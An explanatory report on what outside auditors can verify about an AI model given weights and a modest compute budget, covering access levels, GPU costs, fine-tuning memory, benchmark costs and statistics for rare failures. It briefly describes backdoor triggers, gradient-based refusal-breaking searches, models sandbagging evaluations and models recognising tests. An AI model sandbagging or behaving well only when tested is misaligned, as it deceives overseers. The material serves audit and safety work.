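# What AI auditors can verify with a model's weights but little compute

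## What an auditor checks, and with what access

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system to find risks and check the developer's claims about it. For example, an auditor might receive the files for a language model with 70 billion parameters, along with a short statement from the developer that the model is safe to release. The auditor has one rented server and two weeks to finish. How much of the statement the auditor can confirm depends on what "safe" covers, what the auditor is allowed to do with the model, and how much computing power is available.

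The 70 billion parameters are the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model may process as "com", "put" and "ation". At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. A sampling procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt.

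Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data, which changes its weights. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and an auditor can use it to test how easily those refusals can be removed. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase that no ordinary user would type. Planting one may take only a few hundred malicious training documents, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

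### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Software testers and security researchers have long classified access by how much of a program's internal workings the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted that vocabulary to AI, and much of the later writing on audits uses its version.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to the system and study the outputs. That is enough to run a standard test set, write attacks by hand, or try attacks developed on a different model. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals, such as log-probabilities or some of the activations. The extent of that view varies, but even a little helps. Suppose a change of wording raises the probability of a forbidden answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. A black-box auditor who tries the new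 wording a few times sees only refusals, while an auditor who can read log-probabilities sees that the change worked and can build on it.

White-box access means full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. A gradient measures how the output would change if each input value or weight changed slightly. An auditor can use gradients to calculate which edits to a prompt are likely to make a forbidden answer more probable, whereas a black-box auditor has to find them by trial and error. The auditor can also alter activations to see how the model's behaviour changes, or trace which internal computations produce a given behaviour.

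Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, training settings, deployment details, and the results of the developer's own tests. It is separate from white-box access, not a higher level of it, because an auditor can have either the weights or these materials without the other.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are insufficient for several reasons. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. The usual test sets also tend to miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot distinguish the model's own behavior from the effects of any filter in front of it. When they wrote, all publicly known outside audits of leading models had been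 black-box.

The paper is a survey and an argument rather than an experiment. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which itself evaluates frontier models. The case for white-box attacks was clearest for image classifiers, where an attacker can use gradients to adjust each pixel slightly. Gradients are harder to use on text because it comes in discrete tokens, and the paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

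Researchers disagree about how much access an evaluation needs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part, which they think is more than enough in many cases. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers, and found that sampling outputs was enough for many evaluations in 2023 but might not be for similar evaluations of later models. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the writers having different claims in mind. Black-box tests are a good way to find out how a model behaves under the conditions tested, but a poor way to find out whether someone has hidden a behavior that other conditions would trigger.

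### Computing power as a separate dimension

None of these kinds of access determines how many chips the auditor has, and discussions of access have tended to neglect this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) bases its formal access levels on access to the model, information about it and time to study it, but does not treat computing power as a separate dimension. Casper and colleagues discuss computing power mostly in their appendices, as a form of help that developers might give and as something that poorly funded auditors lack.

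Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access, data and compute as three resources that can each vary while the others stay fixed, and they criticise the debate over access for overlooking the other two. However, they measure compute narrowly, as the number of parameters in the probe, the small network that an auditor trains on a model's outputs or activations to detect something such as lying. This measure excludes the compute needed to run the audited model itself, which for a model with 70 billion parameters can far exceed what the probe needs.

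An auditor can have plenty of computing power but limited access to a model, or the reverse. One hypothetical auditor, a government institute, has thousands of chips but can reach the model only through an API (application programming interface), which lets its programs send prompts and receive replies. It can generate attacks on an enormous scale but cannot see the model's activations. Another, a university group, has the weights but only one server. It can record every activation for any prompt it runs, but it cannot run many prompts or let the model work for days on thousands of long tasks.

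Access and compute can partly replace each other. Some black-box attacks estimate a gradient from the replies to many queries, while an auditor with the weights can compute it directly. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities reduce the random variation in a test result, so an evaluator needs fewer samples. But an auditor with the weights still needs chips to fine-tune a large model at length.

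Three combinations of access and compute serve as reference points:

- In the API-only regime, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- In the weight-access regime, the auditor can inspect, run and lightly modify the model's weights, but on a small compute budget. The reference budget for worked examples is one rented server with eight H100 GPUs, Nvidia chips built for AI work, for two weeks.
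- In the full-compute regime, the auditor has the weights and enough computing power for large-scale fine-tuning, for long tests of the model as an agent (working through a task over many steps with software tools), or for retraining part of the model.

In Casper and colleagues' terms, the API-only auditor has black-box access, while the other two have white-box access and differ only in compute. An API that also returns log-probabilities falls between the first two regimes. An auditor in any of the three regimes may or may not also have outside-the-box information.

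### Holding the weights or working through an interface

An auditor can work on a model's weights without having a copy of them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name. Under structured access, the developer controls how users interact with an AI system, so that they can neither misuse it nor get around the restrictions by modifying or copying it. Shevlane observed that a file of weights is both information and a tool. Anyone who has the file can copy it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back, but the developer can instead keep it on its own servers and let other people use it there. His main subject was the release of AI systems to users in general, but he also suggested that developers could let academic researchers use this kind of access to run interpretability tests (attempts to work out what a model's internal computations do) on a private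 model.

A developer can design an interface to grant some kinds of access and withhold others. Bucknall and Trager list five separate groups of permissions: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and obtaining background such as training data or earlier snapshots of the model. One interface might let an auditor read activations but not change them. Another might accept an auditor's fine-tuning data, train the model on it and return only the new model's answers. OpenAI offered customers roughly this second kind of service for GPT-3.5.

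Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an interface that lets an auditor run any procedure on the model except copying it. In their comparison of methods, it supports every test that white-box access supports. Such an interface is hard to build because a harmless-looking request can leak the model. For example, someone who receives the products of the weights and certain activations may be able to reconstruct the weights. They therefore suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone rule on it. Another option they suggest is for auditors to work in a secure room at the developer's offices.

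An interface is attractive to an auditor with little hardware because the computation runs on the developer's chips. But the auditor can do only what the interface's designers allowed for, the developer may see every experiment, and the auditor has to trust that the interface ran the requested operation on the right model. An auditor with a copy of the model's files can at least check what happens on their own server.

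### Seven types of claim

A developer's statement that a model is "safe to release" usually breaks down into the following types of claims, which require different evidence.

| Type of claim | What the developer asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model has some behaviour or ability | "The model can translate a recipe from Italian." |
| Rate | A behaviour occurs this often on a stated distribution of inputs | "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to customers' refund questions invent a policy." |
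| Absence | A behaviour occurs on no input at all | "No message makes the model insult a customer." |
| Capability ceiling | The model cannot do a task even after a stated amount of elicitation | "Even after a week of expert fine-tuning, the model cannot break into a home router." |
| Identity | Users get the model that the auditor examined | "The shop's help page runs the model in these files." |
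| Process | The developer made the model in a certain way | "The training text contained no private medical records." |
| Safeguard | Certain protections surround the deployed model | "A filter stops requests for bomb recipes before they reach the model." |

Elicitation, in the fourth row, means the effort to bring out a model's full ability, whether by better prompts, by tools or by fine-tuning.

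Developers rarely label their claims this way. "The model does not help people build weapons" might mean that it never helps on any input, that it rarely helps in ordinary use, that it lacks the knowledge to help, or that a filter catches the requests. An auditor has to find out which of these the developer means before choosing a test.

A rate claim is useful only to the extent that the inputs it was measured on resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that if a model correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, an evaluator can expect about the same rate on further questions from that set. Real tasks do not come from a standard set, so the model may perform quite differently on them.

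The version that users get can differ from the one evaluators tested, even without any bad intent. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a good deal in the 20 business days before release.

Process claims are about how a model was developed. Cen and colleagues point out that the same training data can produce a hiring system that discriminates or one that does not, depending on how the developer uses the data. An auditor therefore cannot tell how a model behaves from a true account of its training, and can learn little about where the data came from by seeing the model behave well in tests.

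Claims about safeguards concern things outside the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model (the trained network) from the system that a company builds around it with an interface, data connections and safety filters. The files on the auditor's server contain the model but normally none of these other parts.

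### One example against every input

A single confirmed example establishes a presence claim. If the model translates the recipe, it can translate recipes, even if it fails many times later. Barnett and Thiergart call such a success conclusive and describe it as a lower bound on what the model can do. They add that it is unclear how far an ability seen in one setting carries over to another.

An absence claim covers every input, including those nobody has thought of. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote of ordinary programs in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an online commentary on the remark, traces an exception to the same essay. If a function accepts only finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all. A language model with a limit on input length technically qualifies, but a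 vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 tokens. A billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10^26 of them, and a single untested prompt may be enough to trigger a backdoor. Casper and colleagues state more generally that a finite number of queries to a black box guarantees nothing about untested inputs unless the auditor adds an assumption that connects them to the tested ones.

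Auditors have the same difficulty with claims about a capability ceiling, because they can't test every input or every way of getting the model to perform. Barnett and Thiergart cite the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, programming errors that let data spill past the memory set aside for it. With better supporting software from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The first figure reflected the testers' methods as much as the model's ability. A model may also sandbag, which means performing below its true ability on an evaluation, and this makes a low score even weaker evidence of a ceiling. A ceiling claim is narrower and easier to test if it specifies how much effort goes into eliciting the capability, but Barnett and Thiergart see no principled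 way to tell whether evaluators have got the best out of a model.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) addresses a more abstract version of the problem. It argues that how finely an evaluator can tell inputs apart limits what an evaluation can certify. It builds on an earlier result that a judge comparing what two agents perceive can certify that their perceptions differ but not that they are the same.

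All of this applies to evidence from behaviour, and Barnett and Thiergart limit their conclusion to behavioural evaluations. Casper and colleagues think a model's internals might supply another kind of evidence. Their example is a model that may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor could question it while posing as many different conservatives and liberals, but would have only those conversations as evidence. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations which side a user was on, the model would have nothing to adapt its answers to. That would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any list of well-behaved replies. However, a classifier may fail because it is too weak to find information that the model uses. In 2024, Casper and colleagues considered the thorough analysis of large models' internal computations an open challenge.

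## What a small compute budget buys

The eight H100s in the reference budget's server provide 2,688 GPU-hours over two weeks (8 × 336). In September 2026, Amazon Web Services charged $55.04 an hour for such a server, or $6.88 per H100-hour, according to *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on a question-answering system for scientists. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the same price in November. Two weeks at that rate cost about $18,500.

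An auditor who shops around can pay less than half of that. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, or about $7,900 for the two weeks. Advertised prices are higher than what customers pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, although the two figures came from different samples. AWS also sells short blocks of time in advance. In the summer of 2026, these cost $5.19 per H100-hour in most of its US regions (*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*), or about $13,950 for the reference budget.

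Another cheap option is spot capacity, which the cloud company can take back at short notice. *Spotlight* (2026) found an average spot price of $2.87 per H100-hour across AWS, Google and Microsoft in June 2026. Spot capacity suits jobs that save their progress every few minutes, but not long agent tests. A developer handing over unreleased weights may insist on a particular provider, and the auditor then has to pay that provider's price.

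These prices exclude storage, networking and staff, and providers charge for the server even when it is idle. *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000* (Rojas, 2026) describes an AWS server of this type left unused over a long weekend. An auditor who needs three days to get an unfamiliar model to load will spend a fifth of the budget before running any tests.

### What fits in memory

Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the server has 640 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight takes 140 GB. Two chips can just hold it, but processing text also takes memory, so an auditor would more likely spread the model over four chips and run two copies side by side.

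Full fine-tuning takes far more memory. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores five numbers per parameter: the weight (2 bytes), its gradient (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes), and running averages of the gradient and of its square (4 bytes each), which determine how far each weight moves. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.12 TB for the 70-billion-parameter model. That would fill 14 H100s before counting activations. An auditor can move some of these numbers into the server's ordinary memory, but training is then much slower.

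Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. A language model consists largely of matrices, big grids of weights by which it multiplies its activations. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and adds a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, with about 67 million weights. If B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The auditor chooses the 16, which is the rank of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before, and training changes only A and B.

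Adapters of this rank on all the large matrices of a 70-billion-parameter model contain roughly 200 million numbers, which take a little over 3 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights need only their original two bytes each, since the program stores no gradients or averages for them. The total is about 143 GB plus activations, which fits easily on one server. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, used adapters this way to train an open model with 119 billion parameters to write formal mathematical proofs. A low-rank correction can't make every change that full fine-tuning can, which matters when an auditor uses fine-tuning to look for concealed ability.

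The figures below use the same calculations for a model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open models. All figures exclude activations and other working memory.

| Operation | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | Largest model that fits in 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB | 2 TB | 320 billion |
| Run at 8 bits | 1 | 70 GB | 1 TB | 640 billion |
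| Run at 4 bits | 0.5 | 35 GB | 500 GB | 1.28 trillion |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | slightly over 2 | about 143 GB | slightly over 2 TB | slightly under 320 billion |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 | 1.12 TB | 16 TB | 40 billion |

One server can therefore run a model of up to about 320 billion parameters at 16 bits. The trillion-parameter model would need four such servers. It fits on one only if the auditor rounds its weights to 4 bits, and the 140 GB left over limits how many conversations it can handle at once. Rounding also changes the model slightly, so if the developer serves it at 8 or 16 bits, the auditor is testing a slightly different version, and a small difference in a test score might come from the rounding.

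Newer chips can hold larger models. Eight H200s, with 141 GB of memory each, can hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits with some room to spare. At the reserved price of $5.97 per chip an hour that AWS listed for summer 2026, two weeks would cost about $16,000, less than the H100 server at its list price. Full fine-tuning of a model that size would still take 16 TB of memory, or 200 H100s.

### How much computation two weeks provide

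To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. That is about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, or 140 billion for the 70-billion-parameter model. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits. Real programs fall well short of that, so the estimates below assume 40% of the maximum for reading text and for training, and 10% for writing text and for agent runs, where the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Under those assumptions, the reference budget is enough for the 70-billion-parameter model to read about 28 billion tokens or write about 7 billion.

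Most work on a model's internals uses a tiny part of this budget. An auditor who wants to train a probe might run 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and record the activations. That takes about half a GPU-hour, or $3 at the AWS price. Storage is a bigger problem than computation. If the model has 80 layers with 8,192 activations at each, every token produces 1.3 MB of data, and storing the activations for all the tokens would take more than 6 TB. The auditor can reduce this to 13 GB by keeping only the activations at the last token of each prompt.

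Using gradients to search for a prompt that breaks the model's refusals takes more compute. A search that tries 512 variants of a 100-token prompt at each of 500 steps takes about 2.5 GPU-hours, so running one for each of 100 different forbidden requests takes about 250 GPU-hours.

Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token. The first 2N run the model forwards, the next 2N carry the gradient back through the layers, and the last 2N compute the gradient for each weight. LoRA skips nearly all of that last step, which saves about a third of the computation and a much larger share of the memory. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 10,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, for three passes, takes about 6 GPU-hours, or $40. Even if the real figure is three times higher, an auditor can afford dozens of such runs with different data and settings.

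Retraining is another matter. For D tokens of training data the total is 6ND operations. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

At 40% of the chip's maximum speed, this takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, some 1,600 times the reference budget, and would occupy one server for 62 years. It would cost about $13 million at the cheapest November rate and $30 million at the AWS list price. Even at full speed without a pause, the chips would need more than 1.7 million GPU-hours. Training on 1% of the data would take 16 times the reference budget. An auditor with one server therefore cannot check a developer's account of the training by repeating it.

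Very large models often need less computation than their parameter counts suggest. Most open models with around a trillion parameters are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. A trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters per token needs less than half as much computation per token as the 70-billion-parameter model, but all trillion parameters still have to be in memory.

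### What benchmarks cost

A static benchmark is a fixed list of questions that the model answers one at a time. An agent benchmark gives the model longer tasks, which it works on through a scaffold, the software that provides its tools and carries out its actions. The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation results, collected the costs of running both kinds in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

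Static benchmarks took a lot of compute at first. Running one open model through HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios that Stanford researchers released in 2022, took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours. The upper figure is more than the whole reference budget. Later researchers found that they could cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking of models, because most of the questions added little information beyond what the others provided. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, reduced the 14,000 questions of the general-knowledge test MMLU to 100, with an error of about 2%. These savings are now mostly a convenience for an auditor with the weights and a modern server, because the full MMLU takes between 5 and 6 GPU-hours if the 70-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens per question.

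*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) has the best public figures on what it costs to evaluate agents. It covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and used 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per run. Costs vary widely around that average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used data from the same leaderboard and found that a single task from a set of software repairs cost anywhere from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and scaffold.

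The $40,000 also paid for only one attempt at each task with each combination of model and scaffold. Agents' results vary between attempts, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how reliably they perform. According to the EvalEval article, an agent that scores 60% on single runs of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench can drop to 25% if it has to succeed eight times out of eight. Running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

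This figure overstates what agent testing would cost a small auditor. It covers nine models, many of them at the per-token prices that commercial developers charge, while an auditor usually has one model to examine and, with the weights, pays for GPUs by the hour. The nine benchmarks contain 1,117 tasks, so eight attempts at each task with each of two scaffolds would take 17,872 runs. If the runs averaged 115,000 tokens, they would take about 800 GPU-hours on the 70-billion-parameter model, or $5,500 at the AWS price. An auditor with only API access, paying $1.84 a run, would spend about $33,000.

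The total compute depends heavily on the length of the runs. If a model that reasons at length uses ten times as many tokens, the same programme takes 8,000 GPU-hours and no longer fits the budget. Testing what a model can do over several days of work would exceed it further, since a thousand tasks at 10 million tokens each, with eight attempts, would take about 31,000 GPU-hours. The auditor also has to supply the computers the agent acts on. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to finish in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks.

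In some benchmarks the agent itself needs GPUs, because the task is to train a model. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research-engineering tasks, and one pass uses 56 to 336 H100-hours. Eight passes at the upper figure would use the entire reference budget, leaving nothing to run the model under test. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per pass.

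Cottier estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. But the newest models perform better when more is spent on running them, and Cottier thinks a thorough evaluation of them might cost millions of dollars a year. A fixed budget therefore pays for more testing of older abilities each year, but not enough to catch up with the newest ones.

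### Making agent tests cheaper

The EvalEval article estimates that the compute needed for agent benchmarks can be cut by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. This estimate is based on Ndzomga's method, which keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that nearly all or almost no agents solve do little to distinguish agents. The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and kept the ranking of agents largely intact.

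Later work has improved on that range for some benchmarks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of tasks that preserve the ranking of computer-use agents, which operate a desktop as a person would. Only 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld were enough, but its successor, OSWorld2, required 52 of 63. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 14 tasks from each of the nine leaderboard benchmarks would rank models with reasonable reliability for $8,144, instead of more than $47,000 for the full set.

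Auditors can also shorten the runs. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on the records of earlier agents to predict from a partial run whether the agent would succeed, and stopped the run once the prediction was confident enough. This cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% and changed the agents' measured success rates by only one or two percentage points on average. Using fewer tasks as well should save more compute. But the classifiers were trained on agents that were presumably performing as well as they could, and a model that sandbags might fail in ways the classifiers don't recognize.

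Much of this research aims to rank models, while an auditor usually has one model and needs to know whether it can do something. Ndzomga found that rankings were much more stable than scores when the scaffold changed, and Hardy and colleagues found scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined. Dropping the tasks that few earlier agents could solve is also a poor idea if the auditor is looking for dangerous abilities, because a new ability would show up on those tasks. An auditor checking a claim about a rate also needs as many samples as the claim requires, however well the tasks are chosen.

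Compression does help with choosing a scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that under some conditions even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would barely improve the ranking of the underlying models, because the ranking depended too much on the few scaffolds tested. An auditor who wants to see a model's full ability should therefore try several. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tests a simple procedure that gives every candidate a few tasks, drops the worse half and repeats. On a set of software repairs, it found an agent statistically indistinguishable from the best for 6.6% of the cost of testing every candidate in full, provided each task's cost was known in advance. Published costs also need checking. The leaderboard listed one run at $489, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $42 from its tokens. The difference came from how the leaderboard had counted text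 that the provider had stored for reuse.

The table below applies these estimates to the 70-billion-parameter model unless it lists another. "Cheap" means less than 1% of the reference budget, or about 27 GPU-hours.

| Audit operation | Approximate GPU-hours | On the reference budget |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the weights with those of an earlier version | under 1 | Cheap |
| Record activations for 10,000 prompts and train a probe | 1 | Cheap |
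| Run a static benchmark of 14,000 questions | 5 to 6 | Cheap |
| Fine-tune once with LoRA on 10,000 conversations | 6 to 18 | Cheap |
| Search with gradients for prompts that defeat 100 refusals | 250 | Affordable |
| Fine-tune 50 times with LoRA | 300 to 900 | Affordable |
| Run nine agent benchmarks with two scaffolds and eight attempts per task | 800, if runs are short | Affordable |
| Run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | up to the full 2,688 | Affordable, with little spare memory |
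| Run a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits | needs four servers | Out of reach |
| Fine-tune all the weights with Adam in GPU memory | needs two servers | Out of reach |
| Run 1,000 agent tasks of 10 million tokens, eight attempts each | 31,000 | Out of reach |
| Retrain on 1% of the original data | 44,000 | Out of reach |
| Retrain on all 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | Out of reach |

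## What theory says about sampling outputs and inspecting weights

The number of samples an auditor needs to check a rate claim follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution. An auditor draws n inputs independently and sees no failures, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out every failure rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The upper limit is therefore the p for which

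(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this limit is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. After 3,000 clean samples the limit is 0.0998%, or about one failure in 1,000, and after 3 million it is about one in a million.

One failure among the 3,000 samples would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about one in 630. Someone also has to grade the replies, and if the grader misses half of the failures, the true limit is twice as high.

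Short replies are cheap enough to sample in large numbers. The table assumes prompts of 100 tokens and replies of 200. For short replies, the API prices range from Gemini 2.0 Flash ($0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written) to Claude Opus 4.1 ($15 and $75). *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists these two older models at opposite ends of the price range. Agent runs cost $1.84 each through an API, the average in the $40,000 leaderboard account. The last column shows the cost of running the 70-billion-parameter model on the reference server at the AWS list price.

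| Clean samples | 95% limit on the failure rate | Cost through an API | Cost with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 short replies | 1 in 1,000 | $0.27 to $50 | $2 |
| 3 million short replies | 1 in a million | $270 to $49,500 | $1,800 |
| 3,000 agent runs | 1 in 1,000 | $5,520 | $920 |
| 3 million agent runs | 1 in a million | $5.5 million | $920,000 |

These estimates exclude grading. The whole reference budget would cover about 31 million short replies, which would lower the limit to one in ten million. The 3 million agent runs would take 50 times the budget.

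A popular product with a failure rate just under one in a million can still fail many times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so that rate would mean about 2,500 failures daily. To show that the rate is below one failure a day, an auditor would need 7.5 billion samples with no failures, or roughly 240 times the reference budget.

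### Inputs outside the sampled distribution

The calculation assumes nothing about how the model works, but it does assume that the test inputs come from the distribution named in the claim. Small changes of wording can greatly change the result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safety training. They estimated that one of the original requests had a 5 × 10^-12 chance of getting a harmful reply from the model Phi-4, while one of its rewordings had a 1.5 × 10^-3 chance. Plain sampling could confirm the second figure but not the first, which is far too small. An auditor who sampled only the original wording would have missed the higher risk.

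Backdoors are a more extreme case. If a trigger phrase appears in one in 10 billion ordinary prompts, an auditor who samples 3 million prompts has a 99.97% chance of never seeing it. The resulting limit of one in a million is correct for ordinary prompts, but it offers no protection against someone who knows the phrase and includes it in every prompt.

Sampling may also fail to show how a model behaves in real use if the model can recognise tests. Every prompt in the sample is a test prompt, so the auditor measures the model's behaviour only on prompts it may recognise as tests. More prompts of the same kind only make that measurement more precise. The auditor would need prompts that the model cannot distinguish from real use, and the formula provides no way to check whether the prompts meet that condition.

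### Reading a probability from the model

Log-probabilities let an auditor measure some outputs that would almost never appear in a sample. The probability that a model answers a prompt x with a particular reply, made up of tokens y₁ to y_L, is

P(reply | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_(L−1))

An auditor who has a reply can append it to the prompt and run the model once over the whole text. This forward pass gives the probability of each token in the reply given the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the reply. If each token of a 20-token reply has a probability of 25%, the whole reply has a probability of about 10^-12. An auditor would have to sample about a trillion replies on average to see it once, but can calculate its probability in a fraction of a second. An API also allows this calculation if it returns log-probabilities for text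 that the auditor supplies.

The result is exact but covers only one wording. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method to measure how likely several Claude models were to give a specific sentence of instructions for making a dangerous substance. They acknowledged that the same instructions in a different order would count as a different output. They also measured the probability of a revealing keyword at the right place in the sentence. This takes just as little compute but assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's reply. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies repeatedly instead and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in them.

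An auditor can estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular word by combining sampling with log-probabilities. The auditor samples ordinary replies and, at each position before the word has appeared, adds up the probability that the model gave it as the next token. Every reply contributes to the estimate, even if the word never appears. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used this method to get reference values for events as rare as one in a billion, with an estimated standard error of about 1%. They calculated that plain sampling would need around 100 billion replies to get within 10%. The method works only when the event is the appearance of a particular token, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often a model helps with a crime.

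### Estimating rare behaviour

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) take a model and an exactly specified distribution of inputs, and try to estimate how often the output has a yes-or-no property that is too rare to show up in a sample. Plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero for such a property, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

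Part of the motivation was that a model might behave well only in training. An auditor could define a distribution broad enough to give every input the model might meet in deployment at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The auditor would have to define "catastrophic" strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident.

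Their experiments were much more modest. They used transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers, and inputs made of independently drawn tokens, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They estimated the probability that the model would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

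Importance sampling worked best. The auditor draws inputs from an altered distribution q, in which the event is common, and corrects for the alteration by giving each success a weight:

estimate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × [1 if the event occurs, 0 if not]

Here p(x) is the probability of input x in the original distribution. If the altered distribution q makes an input 10,000 times as likely, a success on that input counts as one ten-thousandth of a success. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every input that causes the event, but a badly chosen q makes individual estimates very unreliable.

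Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, in which the auditor fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. This doesn't require finding an input that causes the event. The better of their two versions was less accurate than importance sampling but clearly more accurate than plain sampling. They think the approach is worth pursuing because some inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but an auditor can easily estimate the hash's probability by treating the outputs as random.

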